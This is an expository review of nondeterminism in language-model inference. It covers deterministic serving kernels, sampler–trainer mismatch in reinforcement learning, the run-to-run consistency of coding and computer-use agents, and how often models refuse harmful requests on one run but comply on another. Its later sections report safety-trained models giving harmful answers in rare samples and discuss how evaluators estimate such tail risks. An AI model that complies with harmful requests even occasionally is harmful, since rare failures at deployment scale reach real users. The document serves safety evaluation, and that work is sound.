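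In the lab's speed test, a server with one GPU generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds (62% more than the default) with an improved attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode. vLLM, another widely used serving program, offers batch invariance as an option that operators turn on when starting the server.

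The slowdown from requiring deterministic answers depends heavily on the traffic. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second in its normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks it. The server recomputes a block of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size and keeps the tokens that match. If one doesn't, it returns to the last matching token. The server checks only requests that must be repeatable, and more than half of requests never need a correction. *CoRun* (2026) also keeps most of the ordinary kernels but fills each batch to a constant size, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels.

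Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) achieve the smallest slowdown so far in *Detent*. They observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving software switches between kernels, or changes their settings, as the batch changes. Detent fixes the few values that determine these choices and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. Across two models and two serving programs, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the default, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the programs' own deterministic modes.

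The upper end of that second range is misleading because the worst results came from servers receiving requests faster than they could answer them. In two tests where each system ran within its own capacity, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent. However, one test with long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for chats with short prompts as it did with the right settings. An operator who knows the traffic well can now get repeatable answers for perhaps 5% to 20% more time per token, but the slowdown may be much larger for others.

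The existing deterministic modes also fail in some cases. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) compared the logits for identical texts while changing the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, and whether it reused stored results. It also compared the logits for tokens the model had written with those for the same tokens supplied in a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four vLLM and SGLang configurations failed some comparisons of every kind, and one vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. The text is often the same even when the logits differ, and Qin and colleagues do not regard every mismatch as a bug. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons, but was slower than the default modes and SGLang's deterministic modes.

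Batch invariance does not ensure that different GPUs produce the same text. Yuan and colleagues proposed storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This keeps differences between GPUs rare but makes the arithmetic slower. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition in the linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. Across three types of GPU, three models and four benchmarks, greedy decoding then produced different text on only one problem. They traced that difference to an attention kernel they had not replaced.

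### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Rounding can cause more serious problems during reinforcement learning, which normally uses two programs. A sampler built for speed generates answers, and a trainer recomputes the probability of every token in them to calculate the weight updates. Both programs use the same weights but different kernels, so their probabilities differ slightly. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, Xin and colleagues found that an ordinary trainer matched the sampler's probabilities exactly for only 1% to 48% of tokens, depending on the training step.

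The basic training method assumes that the answers come from the model the trainer is updating. If the sampler gives an answer y the probability π_s(y) and the trainer gives it π_t(y), the correct average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_s}\!\left[\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_s(y)}\,R(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi_t(y)\right]$$

Here R(y) is the reward, and the last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more likely. The fraction, called an importance weight, is 1 when the programs agree. If they disagree and the fraction is left out, the model learns from the answers of a slightly different model.

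Small discrepancies can compound across tokens. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% lower than the sampler's at each of 4,096 tokens, the weight for the whole answer would be 0.017 instead of 1. Real discrepancies go in both directions and largely cancel out, but not always.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without the importance weight, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as the divergence between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities rose sharply. With the weight, the divergence stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes, and training went smoothly. In the third run, the researchers made the sampler and trainer identical to the last bit, so the divergence was exactly zero, and training went smoothly without any correction.

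The post shows only one run of each kind, so it does not establish how often such collapses happen, but it does show that exact agreement is not the only remedy. Xin and colleagues saw the same contrast with a smaller model. With ordinary kernels, its reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500, and its accuracy on AIME fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matching kernels, training stayed stable through step 600 but took 1.18 times as long per token. They chose a training recipe already known to collapse in bfloat16, so the experiment tests whether matching kernels prevent collapse more than it tests how common collapse is. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model.

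### Repeatable arithmetic and insensitive models

Batch-invariant kernels make a model's output repeatable but not more tolerant of rounding, because nearly tied tokens stay nearly tied. Xin and colleagues' accuracy tests show the difference. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using greedy decoding at three levels of server load. With the default software, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33. The corresponding numbers for Llama 3.1 70B were 484 and 16. Although the software was far from deterministic, both models tolerated the rounding on at least 97% of the problems. The models solved these problems about 94% of the time, so the results are only weak evidence about harder ones.

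With Detent, by contrast, the load did not affect the answers as long as the settings were fixed. But the settings that were fastest at low load added numbers in a different order from the settings tuned for higher loads. Qwen solved 93.48% of the problems with the low-load settings and 94.16% with the high-load settings, so at least nine problems changed between right and wrong. Each group of settings produced the same answers every time, so repeating the runs with either one would not have revealed that those nine results depended on rounding.

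A developer who wants to know how sensitive a model is therefore has to vary the arithmetic deliberately, for example by changing the batch size or the type of GPU. *Beyond Reproducibility* suggests looking for uncertain tokens in a single run instead, which takes less compute. For greedy decoding, it would be better to check the gaps that Cooper and colleagues measured. These gaps show where rounding could change a word, but the developer would still have to continue the text from there to find out whether the new word changes the answer.

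## Do agents repeat their own results?

When an agent runs a different search, it gets back different files or web pages, and its later decisions depend on them. A tiny difference in rounding can therefore leave two runs working from different information, whereas in a chatbot it would change only the chatbot's own text.

This happened in the pair of coding runs that diverged when one chose to "search for" some code and the other to "check" it. Bjarnason and colleagues had asked Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, to add a method to part of Django, a web framework. One run guessed which file it needed and searched only there, while the other searched the whole directory. The first run put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second examined the code more carefully and put the method in the right place.

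The researchers attribute the opposite outcomes to the different searches. That is plausible, but the failed run had found the right file, so its mistake may have had little to do with how it searched. Resuming each run many times from just after its search would show how much the search mattered.

### When a run can recover

Many differences between runs have no effect on the result. An agent can look up a customer's booking before or after it reads the refund policy and still reach the same decision. It can also make a mistake, see an error message and correct it. But if it refunds the wrong booking or deletes a file that has no backup, it may be unable to repair the damage later.

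A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose that at each step an agent goes off course with probability a, and that an agent already off course recovers with probability r. The probability that it is on course after n steps is

$$\frac{r}{a+r}+\frac{a}{a+r}\,(1-a-r)^n$$

The table uses a = 0.01 and counts a run as a success if it ends on course.

| | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
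| No recovery: runs that succeed | 61% | 13% |
| No recovery: pairs of runs with different results | 48% | 23% |
| 20% chance of recovery per step: runs that succeed | 95% | 95% |
| 20% chance of recovery per step: pairs with different results | 9% | 9% |

Task length hardly matters when agents can recover, but without recovery, success becomes much rarer as the task gets longer. The 200-step runs agree with each other more often than the 50-step runs do, but only because most of the 200-step runs fail.

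### Coding agents at temperature zero

The Django runs belong to a set of 60,000. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it. They ran each combination on 500 software bugs ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten more times at temperature zero. Depending on the combination and temperature, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart.

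Far more tasks changed result than those scores suggest. The share of tasks with mixed results over five runs equals pass@5 minus pass^5, which is 27% for the agent built on Devstral-2 and 37% for the one built on DeepSWE-preview. (The paper describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but that figure is actually the largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5.)

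Temperature zero only delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, its median position moved from the 5th token to the 56th, and for Qwen3-32B from the 9th to the 32nd. In the Django example, the runs first differed before the first tool call, so the environment can't have caused that difference.

In all six combinations, the scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended temperature, though the increases may be due to chance. DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer tasks at temperature zero, 20.4% instead of 31.4%, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed.

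The choice of scaffold made a larger difference. Devstral-2 solved about 64% of the tasks with the simple scaffold and 35% with the more elaborate one. Four extra attempts raised the share of tasks solved at least once by 12.7 percentage points with the simple scaffold and 24.9 with the elaborate one, so with the elaborate scaffold there were many more tasks that the agent could solve but didn't solve reliably.

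### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested a wider range of models, 15 in all, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. The larger benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that call for web searches, file reading and calculation, and the agent's short answer must match a reference answer. In the other, τ-bench, the agent deals with an airline's customers and succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

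In the corrected version published at ICML, outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Newer models were not reliably more consistent across the two benchmarks. Consistency was generally higher on τ-bench, probably because an airline agent has fewer possible actions than one searching the web. Leaving out the 24 faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency.

GAIA also sorts questions by the number of steps they need, from one or two up to six or more, which allows a rough check on whether differences accumulate. Some models were less consistent on the longer tasks and others were more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the greater consistency to repeated failure on tasks that were too hard. The simple model above produces the same pattern when agents can't recover. But longer tasks are also harder in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.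 Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to increase the variation, but left testing this for future work.

The agents were much more consistent in which actions they took than in what order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues call this the "what but not when" pattern and see it as a weakness in planning. Part of the gap comes from how consistency is measured, because a change of order alone lowers the score for order but not the one for choice of actions. Some changes of order are also harmless, such as checking the departure time before the price, though others matter, such as opening an account before verifying the caller's identity.

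### Why smaller models can look steadier

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

A simpler explanation is that smaller models fail more often. An agent with an average success rate μ has an outcome consistency of at least (2μ − 1)². That minimum is 0.64 for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time and zero for one that succeeds half the time. The paper's appendix says the measure is adjusted for the agent's accuracy, but the formula divides by the same maximum variance for every agent. Comparing models on tasks that each of them solves at least once would be fairer.

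The settings may also have favored smaller models. The five models that the paper classes as "efficient" all ran at temperature zero. Six others, all reasoning models, kept their providers' default settings and probably sampled their words. If a reasoning model varied more than a small one, sampling rather than size may explain the difference.

The τ-bench comparison uses only 26 tasks, each run five times. The standard error of an agent's average consistency can therefore be as high as 0.09, so small differences between models are unreliable.

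### The model and its surroundings

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that any remaining variation would come from rounding and similar causes. Besides the reasoning models, the test environments can also add variation. GAIA agents use the live web, where a page can change, load slowly or fail to load between runs. The customer in τ-bench is itself a language model, and its replies can differ even if the agent says the same thing. The results therefore reflect variation in the agent's surroundings as well as the model's internal randomness.

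The law of total variance separates these influences. Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let s stand for everything outside the model that can change between runs. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid s)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s]\big)$$

The first term is the variation that would remain if the surroundings stayed the same, and the second is the variation that the surroundings cause. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when a website is working and 10% of the time when it isn't, and the site works half the time. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from the model and 0.16 from the website. An evaluator who didn't know the website was sometimes down would calculate an outcome consistency of zero, but it would be 0.64 if the website always worked or never did.

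Developers should care whether a wrong answer came from the model's own randomness or from its environment, although customers may not. Retraining the model to tolerate noise can't fix a website that keeps failing, but training it to try another source might help.

To measure only the variation that comes from the model, an evaluator needs a complete copy of the environment that always responds to the same actions in the same way. Replaying web pages recorded during an earlier run isn't enough, because the agent may open a page that the earlier run never visited. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 97 tasks in industrial data analysis, comes close. Its agents attempt each task three times in isolated software containers with fixed data, fixed versions of the analysis software and no network access. But runs have a time limit, so a slow server could cut off one attempt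 and not another.

### Making the model deterministic

The opposite approach is to remove the model's randomness and see how much variation is left. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, did this with agents that operate a desktop computer by viewing screenshots, clicking and typing. They used the OSWorld benchmark, on which a strong agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

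For three smaller models, they compared ordinary sampling at temperature 0.7 with greedy decoding on batch-invariant software, which should always produce the same action from the same instructions and screenshots. In another test, they had the model write a plan once and reuse it in every run. Each cell gives the average success rate of a single run, followed by the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

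| Model | Ordinary sampling | Deterministic model | Deterministic model, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% | 31.3% / 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% | 26.2% / 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

Even the deterministic models often failed to repeat a success. After one successful run, the chance that two further runs also succeeded was 57% for Qwen, 69% for OpenCUA and 71% for UI-TARS. These percentages are the second figure divided by the first, and they would have been 100% if the model and the computer had both behaved identically every time.

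Much of the remaining variation probably came from the computer. For example, a window that opens a moment later produces a different screenshot, and a deterministic model can respond with a different click. The batch-invariant software may also have failed in some cases, or another part of the agent may have varied.

With the model's randomness removed, OpenCUA solved 20 more tasks in all three runs and UI-TARS solved 19 more, but Qwen solved 20 fewer. This may be because a greedy model keeps choosing its preferred approach, which helps only if that approach works. With the fixed plan, Qwen returned to about its original level, but UI-TARS lost most of its improvement.

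Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then tested larger models on desktops with cosmetic differences. One of the three runs used the original desktop and the other two used altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three runs when the desktop stayed the same, but 55.7% when it varied. GPT-5's score fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed. This experiment tests robustness to changed inputs, but its results make it more believable that accidental differences between screenshots could also change a result.

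### Unclear instructions and changing plans

An unclear instruction can turn a harmless difference between runs into a failure. Suppose a user asks an agent to export a chart but doesn't name a file format, and the checking program accepts only PNG files. An agent that chooses PNG in one run and JPEG in the next passes only once, although both choices are reasonable. If the instruction names the format, the agent can still vary in how it finds the export menu, but that variation doesn't affect the result.

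Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this by rewriting the instructions to state what the checking program required, while trying not to give away the solution. Separately, they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry up to five times after a failure. In one version the agent learned only that it had failed, and in another a simulated user explained what was wrong. They also combined the clearer instructions with a plan that they refined over two rounds. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved in all three runs.

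| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
| Retries without explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 and Claude succeed more often and repeat their successes more often. After one success, the chance of two more rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude. It stayed at about 70% for Kimi, so Kimi's small gain in the table came from solving more tasks rather than solving them more reliably.

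The retry results are less comparable because each run could include up to five extra attempts. They do show that an explanation helps, especially for Kimi. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions did slightly better than several attempts with unclear ones.

The refined plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. A plan can reduce variation by steering every run towards the same approach, but it has to suit the particular agent. The clearer instructions and the simulated user's explanations also drew on the checking program, which ordinary users don't have. But a real user knows what they wanted, so an agent that asks instead of guessing could gain some of the same benefit.

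The study doesn't support a ranking of these causes for any single model, because it removed the model's randomness only from small models and tested clearer instructions and refined plans only on large ones. The figures still show that developers can make agents more repeatable without making them deterministic.

### Passing once and passing every time

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) reports repeated runs of more recent models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. A program marks each result as a pass, a partial success or a failure. Five agents each attempted the same 50 tasks five times. The share of tasks whose mark changed between runs was 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5, 24% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

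GPT-5.6 Sol tried five times to annotate genetic variants for clinical use. It passed on the first, second and fourth attempts and failed on the third and fifth. Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks on all five attempts at a task about pricing stock options.

The marking did not cause these changes. The researchers ran the marking program five times on the same saved output for each of 108 tasks, and it always gave the same verdict. They also excluded runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed test environment. The percentages still combine the effects of sampling, rounding and differences in the agents' surroundings, which the researchers did not separate.

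The most detailed results come from a separate set of runs, in which Sonnet 4.6 attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. Its overall success rate was 19.3%, which implies that it passed the other 12 tasks in about 40% of attempts. Its scores on most tasks varied little between attempts, with a median standard deviation of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the tasks it passed only some of the time, the standard deviation was 0.35, so its scores varied widely rather than staying close to the pass threshold. Differences between runs of the same task accounted for 22% of the total variation in scores, close to the estimates for Devstral-2 and for reasoning models.

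Only 25.3% of the 87 tasks changed mark, compared with 46% in the set of 50. The researchers drew those 50 tasks at random from the 87 and used the same configuration, so they would have expected about 13 to change, rather than the 23 that did. They treat the gap as a reminder that five runs are only a sample. But chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, so something may also have changed between the two sets of runs, such as the provider's servers or the agent's tools. Without Sonnet 4.6, the range for the original five agents would be 18% to 28%.

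A single recorded score can be too high or too low. On tasks where an agent's mark varied in the repeats, its average repeat score was lower than the recorded score if it had passed the recorded run and higher if it had failed. This is bound to happen, because the recorded score was already the highest or lowest possible. Over all 50 tasks, these differences nearly canceled out for every agent, so the average score was a fair summary even though many individual results were not.

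Sediqin and colleagues did not test a way to reduce the variation. A newer model was not always steadier. Claude Opus 5.5's mark changed between runs on 38% of the 50 tasks, compared with 22% for Opus 5, but it varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of Terminal-Bench tasks switched between pass and fail. The five agents recorded 180 passes in total in their first runs, but 68 of these became failures in at least one later run.

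## Does randomness change whether a model behaves safely?

A model can refuse a harmful request on one run and comply with it on the next. Safety benchmarks usually send each request only once, so they can miss this inconsistency.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested whether randomness changes how four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters respond to harmful requests. Each model answered 876 requests from two standard benchmarks 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled all 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose answers received more than one label.

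| Model | All 20 runs | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

A user who asks twice would see a change much less often than this. The table counts a request if even one run differs from the others, and many of the changes were only between refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as refusal, the average share of requests counted across all 20 runs falls from 24.9% to 11.4%, and 2.4% of individual answers differ from the usual verdict on their request. Two runs picked at random would then disagree on between 2.5% and 4.8% of requests, and the refusal would come first in half of those cases.

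### Inconsistent judges

Some of the changes came from the judge, Haiku, rather than the model it was judging. Haiku ran at its default temperature, so it could give the same text different labels. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5 produced identical text in all five runs for 154 requests, and Haiku gave mixed labels to nine of them (5.8%). At that rate over all 876 requests, the judge alone would account for about 51 of the 81 changes that Larsen recorded for Qwen2.5 at temperature zero. With Llama, Haiku gave mixed labels to only one of 643 such requests, so its consistency depends heavily on the answers it judges.

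A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled the answers of two of the models and agreed with Haiku on 89.1% of them. Most answers were refusals, so two judges who assigned the same mix of labels at random would still have agreed on 71%. The judges agreed much less on compliance and partial help. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one judge labeled as compliance, both gave that label to only 1,417, or 41%. For partial help, the share was 39%. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error therefore doesn't explain all of the label changes, although this filter probably also removed some real borderline cases.

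*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that refusal verdicts are much steadier than wording under greedy decoding. Only 12% to 58% of answers repeated exactly, but the verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. These changes nearly canceled out, so the study's main score moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight repeats per model.

### Borderline requests

The reassuring interpretation of these results is that models answer inconsistently mainly when it is unclear whether an answer would do harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 80% of its answers had the most common label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Sometimes reproducing a copyrighted passage is much less worrying than sometimes helping a user to hurt someone.

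But 22% of the 118 hacking requests were also unstable, which is harder to dismiss. The category figures also don't match the rest of the paper. Copyright, hacking and misinformation alone would account for about 132 unstable requests, but the highest total for any single model is 125. Larsen may have combined results from several models, in which case some of the apparent instability is a difference between models.

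Larsen also measured how often smaller numbers of runs gave the same label as the majority of all 20. For Llama, one run matched the majority 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. At temperature zero, one run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time. One run per request may therefore be enough to estimate a model's average refusal rate on a large benchmark.

The majority label is a poor standard for safety, though. If a model complies with a request in five of 20 runs, the majority label is "refusal", and a test run that shows a refusal counts as accurate.

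### What thousands of samples reveal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for rarer harmful answers. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Each model gave one answer to each request by greedy decoding and 10,000 by sampling at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

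| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the ranking of the models depended on the number of samples per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 when that number was small, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples.

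A language model judged these answers as well, and with 10,000 samples per request, even a very low error rate can distort the result. If the judge mislabeled one harmless answer in 10,000, it would wrongly flag 63% of requests at least once. Olmo's result suggests that the judge did better than this, because a uniform error rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the judge mislabeled Llama's answers far more often than Olmo's. The choice of judge can matter a great deal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 requests from the older Llama 2 7B. A search for stock refusal phrases counted at least one answer as harmful for 100% of the requests, while a language model judge did so for 50%.

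A single test run can show what a model usually does, as the reassuring interpretation holds, and still certify very little about its safety, as the worrying one holds. A model that refuses a request in 999 runs out of 1,000 will almost always pass a single test, but that test gives almost no information about the one run in which the model doesn't refuse. The evidence for both interpretations comes from small or older models, and current frontier models may have very different failure rates.

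### Rare failures at scale

The pass@k formula also applies to rare failures. If each of n independent uses produces a harmful answer with probability p, the expected number of harmful answers is np and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 100,000, the expected number is ten and the probability of at least one is 99.995%. The two quantities are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. Their formula sets the probability of at least one harmful answer equal to the expected number, which is one. The probability is actually 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful answer.

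Real requests have different probabilities. For n requests with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the aggregate risk as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Evaluators don't know all these probabilities, and a few requests may account for most of the risk. Suppose one request in 1,000 produces a harmful answer 10% of the time and the others never do. The average is 1 in 10,000, so 100,000 requests from ordinary users would lead to about ten harmful answers. But an evaluator who picked 100 requests at random and ran each 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of picking no risky requests and therefore seeing 100,000 harmless answers.

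An average failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 safety-related prompts 100 times each at temperature zero and calculated the expected number of incidents per 100,000 uses:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 |
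| Also other answers that should have been refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma fails 2.5 to 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition. Neither column shows how often incidents would occur in ordinary use, because Broadwater chose prompts from risk categories and most users rarely send anything similar.

These averages also don't show how much randomness contributes to the failures. Gemma's rate of 19.5% could come entirely from about 18 prompts that fail every time. Raising the temperature to 0.8 hardly changed the failure rates of three of the four models in the study and lowered GPT-OSS's from about 8% to 3%. Random sampling therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the failures.

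### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a model gets through n independent runs without a failure. An evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p if a model that failed at rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
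|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
| 3 | above 63% |
| 20 | above 14% |
| 2,995 | above 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | above 1 in 10,000 |

Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, which helps to identify the usual verdict but provides almost no information about rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs if none fail and about 4,740 if one does. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the evaluator needs twice as many runs.

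The conclusion an evaluator can draw also depends on how the runs are divided among requests. Three thousand clean runs of one request put an upper limit on the failure rate for that request at those settings. If each clean run instead uses a different request drawn at random from real use, the limit applies to the average failure rate over that use, and one particular request could still fail every time.

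Evaluators can reduce the number of runs with importance sampling. Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If π(y) is the probability of answer y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the altered one, k answers give the estimate

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

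where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. The results generally matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, so 500 answers could be enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

The method requires access to the model's weights. Its smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion, also cannot be checked against the 10,000 ordinary samples used as the reference.

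Angell and colleagues used these estimates to compare 309 of the requests with 25 rewordings of each. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million for the original wording and 1 in 700 for the riskiest rewording. Repeated safe answers to one wording are therefore weak evidence that a model will answer another wording safely, although this difference comes from changing the input, not from internal randomness.

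### Forecasting what testing can't reach

A developer can afford 30,000 runs but not a rehearsal of billions of uses. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict the riskiest requests in a large deployment from a much smaller test:

1. They estimated, for each test request, the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output.
2. They ranked the requests and took the ten with the highest probabilities.
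3. They fitted a curve to these ten and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. The curve assumes that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

with the constants C and c taken from the data. Suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every further factor of ten. That gives 10⁻²·⁷, or about 0.2%, for one request in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁸, or about 1.7%, for one in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, explains why a curve of this kind is plausible. It does not guarantee that ten requests are enough to find the right one.

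When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all test sizes. The average error was much larger, at about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

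Most of these tests calculated the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which requires no sampling. A model can express the same dangerous information in many other ways, so the true risk may be higher. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of its runs. All the forecasts depend on users sending the same kinds of requests as the evaluators did, and none covered a deployment more than a thousand times the size of the test.

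Angell and colleagues used their estimates for harmful answers of any wording instead of the fixed sentence. From 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they could reliably predict how likely the other 70% were to include a request above a given level of risk. This test was easier because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first. They also split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups.

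Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast how results change when each request is run many more times. In safety testing, pass@k is the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer in k runs. Researchers often fit a power law to pass@k for small k and extend it to larger k. However, the extended curve can exceed 100%, and the fitted values have correlated errors because they all come from the same samples.

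Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the requests' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They choose its two parameters, α and β, to fit the number of failures observed for each request. The forecast is then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. The spread matters a great deal. If every request fails once in 1,000 runs on average, 63% of requests will fail at least once in 1,000 runs. With the same average but α = 0.5 and β = 499.5, only about 42% will, because the failures are concentrated in fewer requests.

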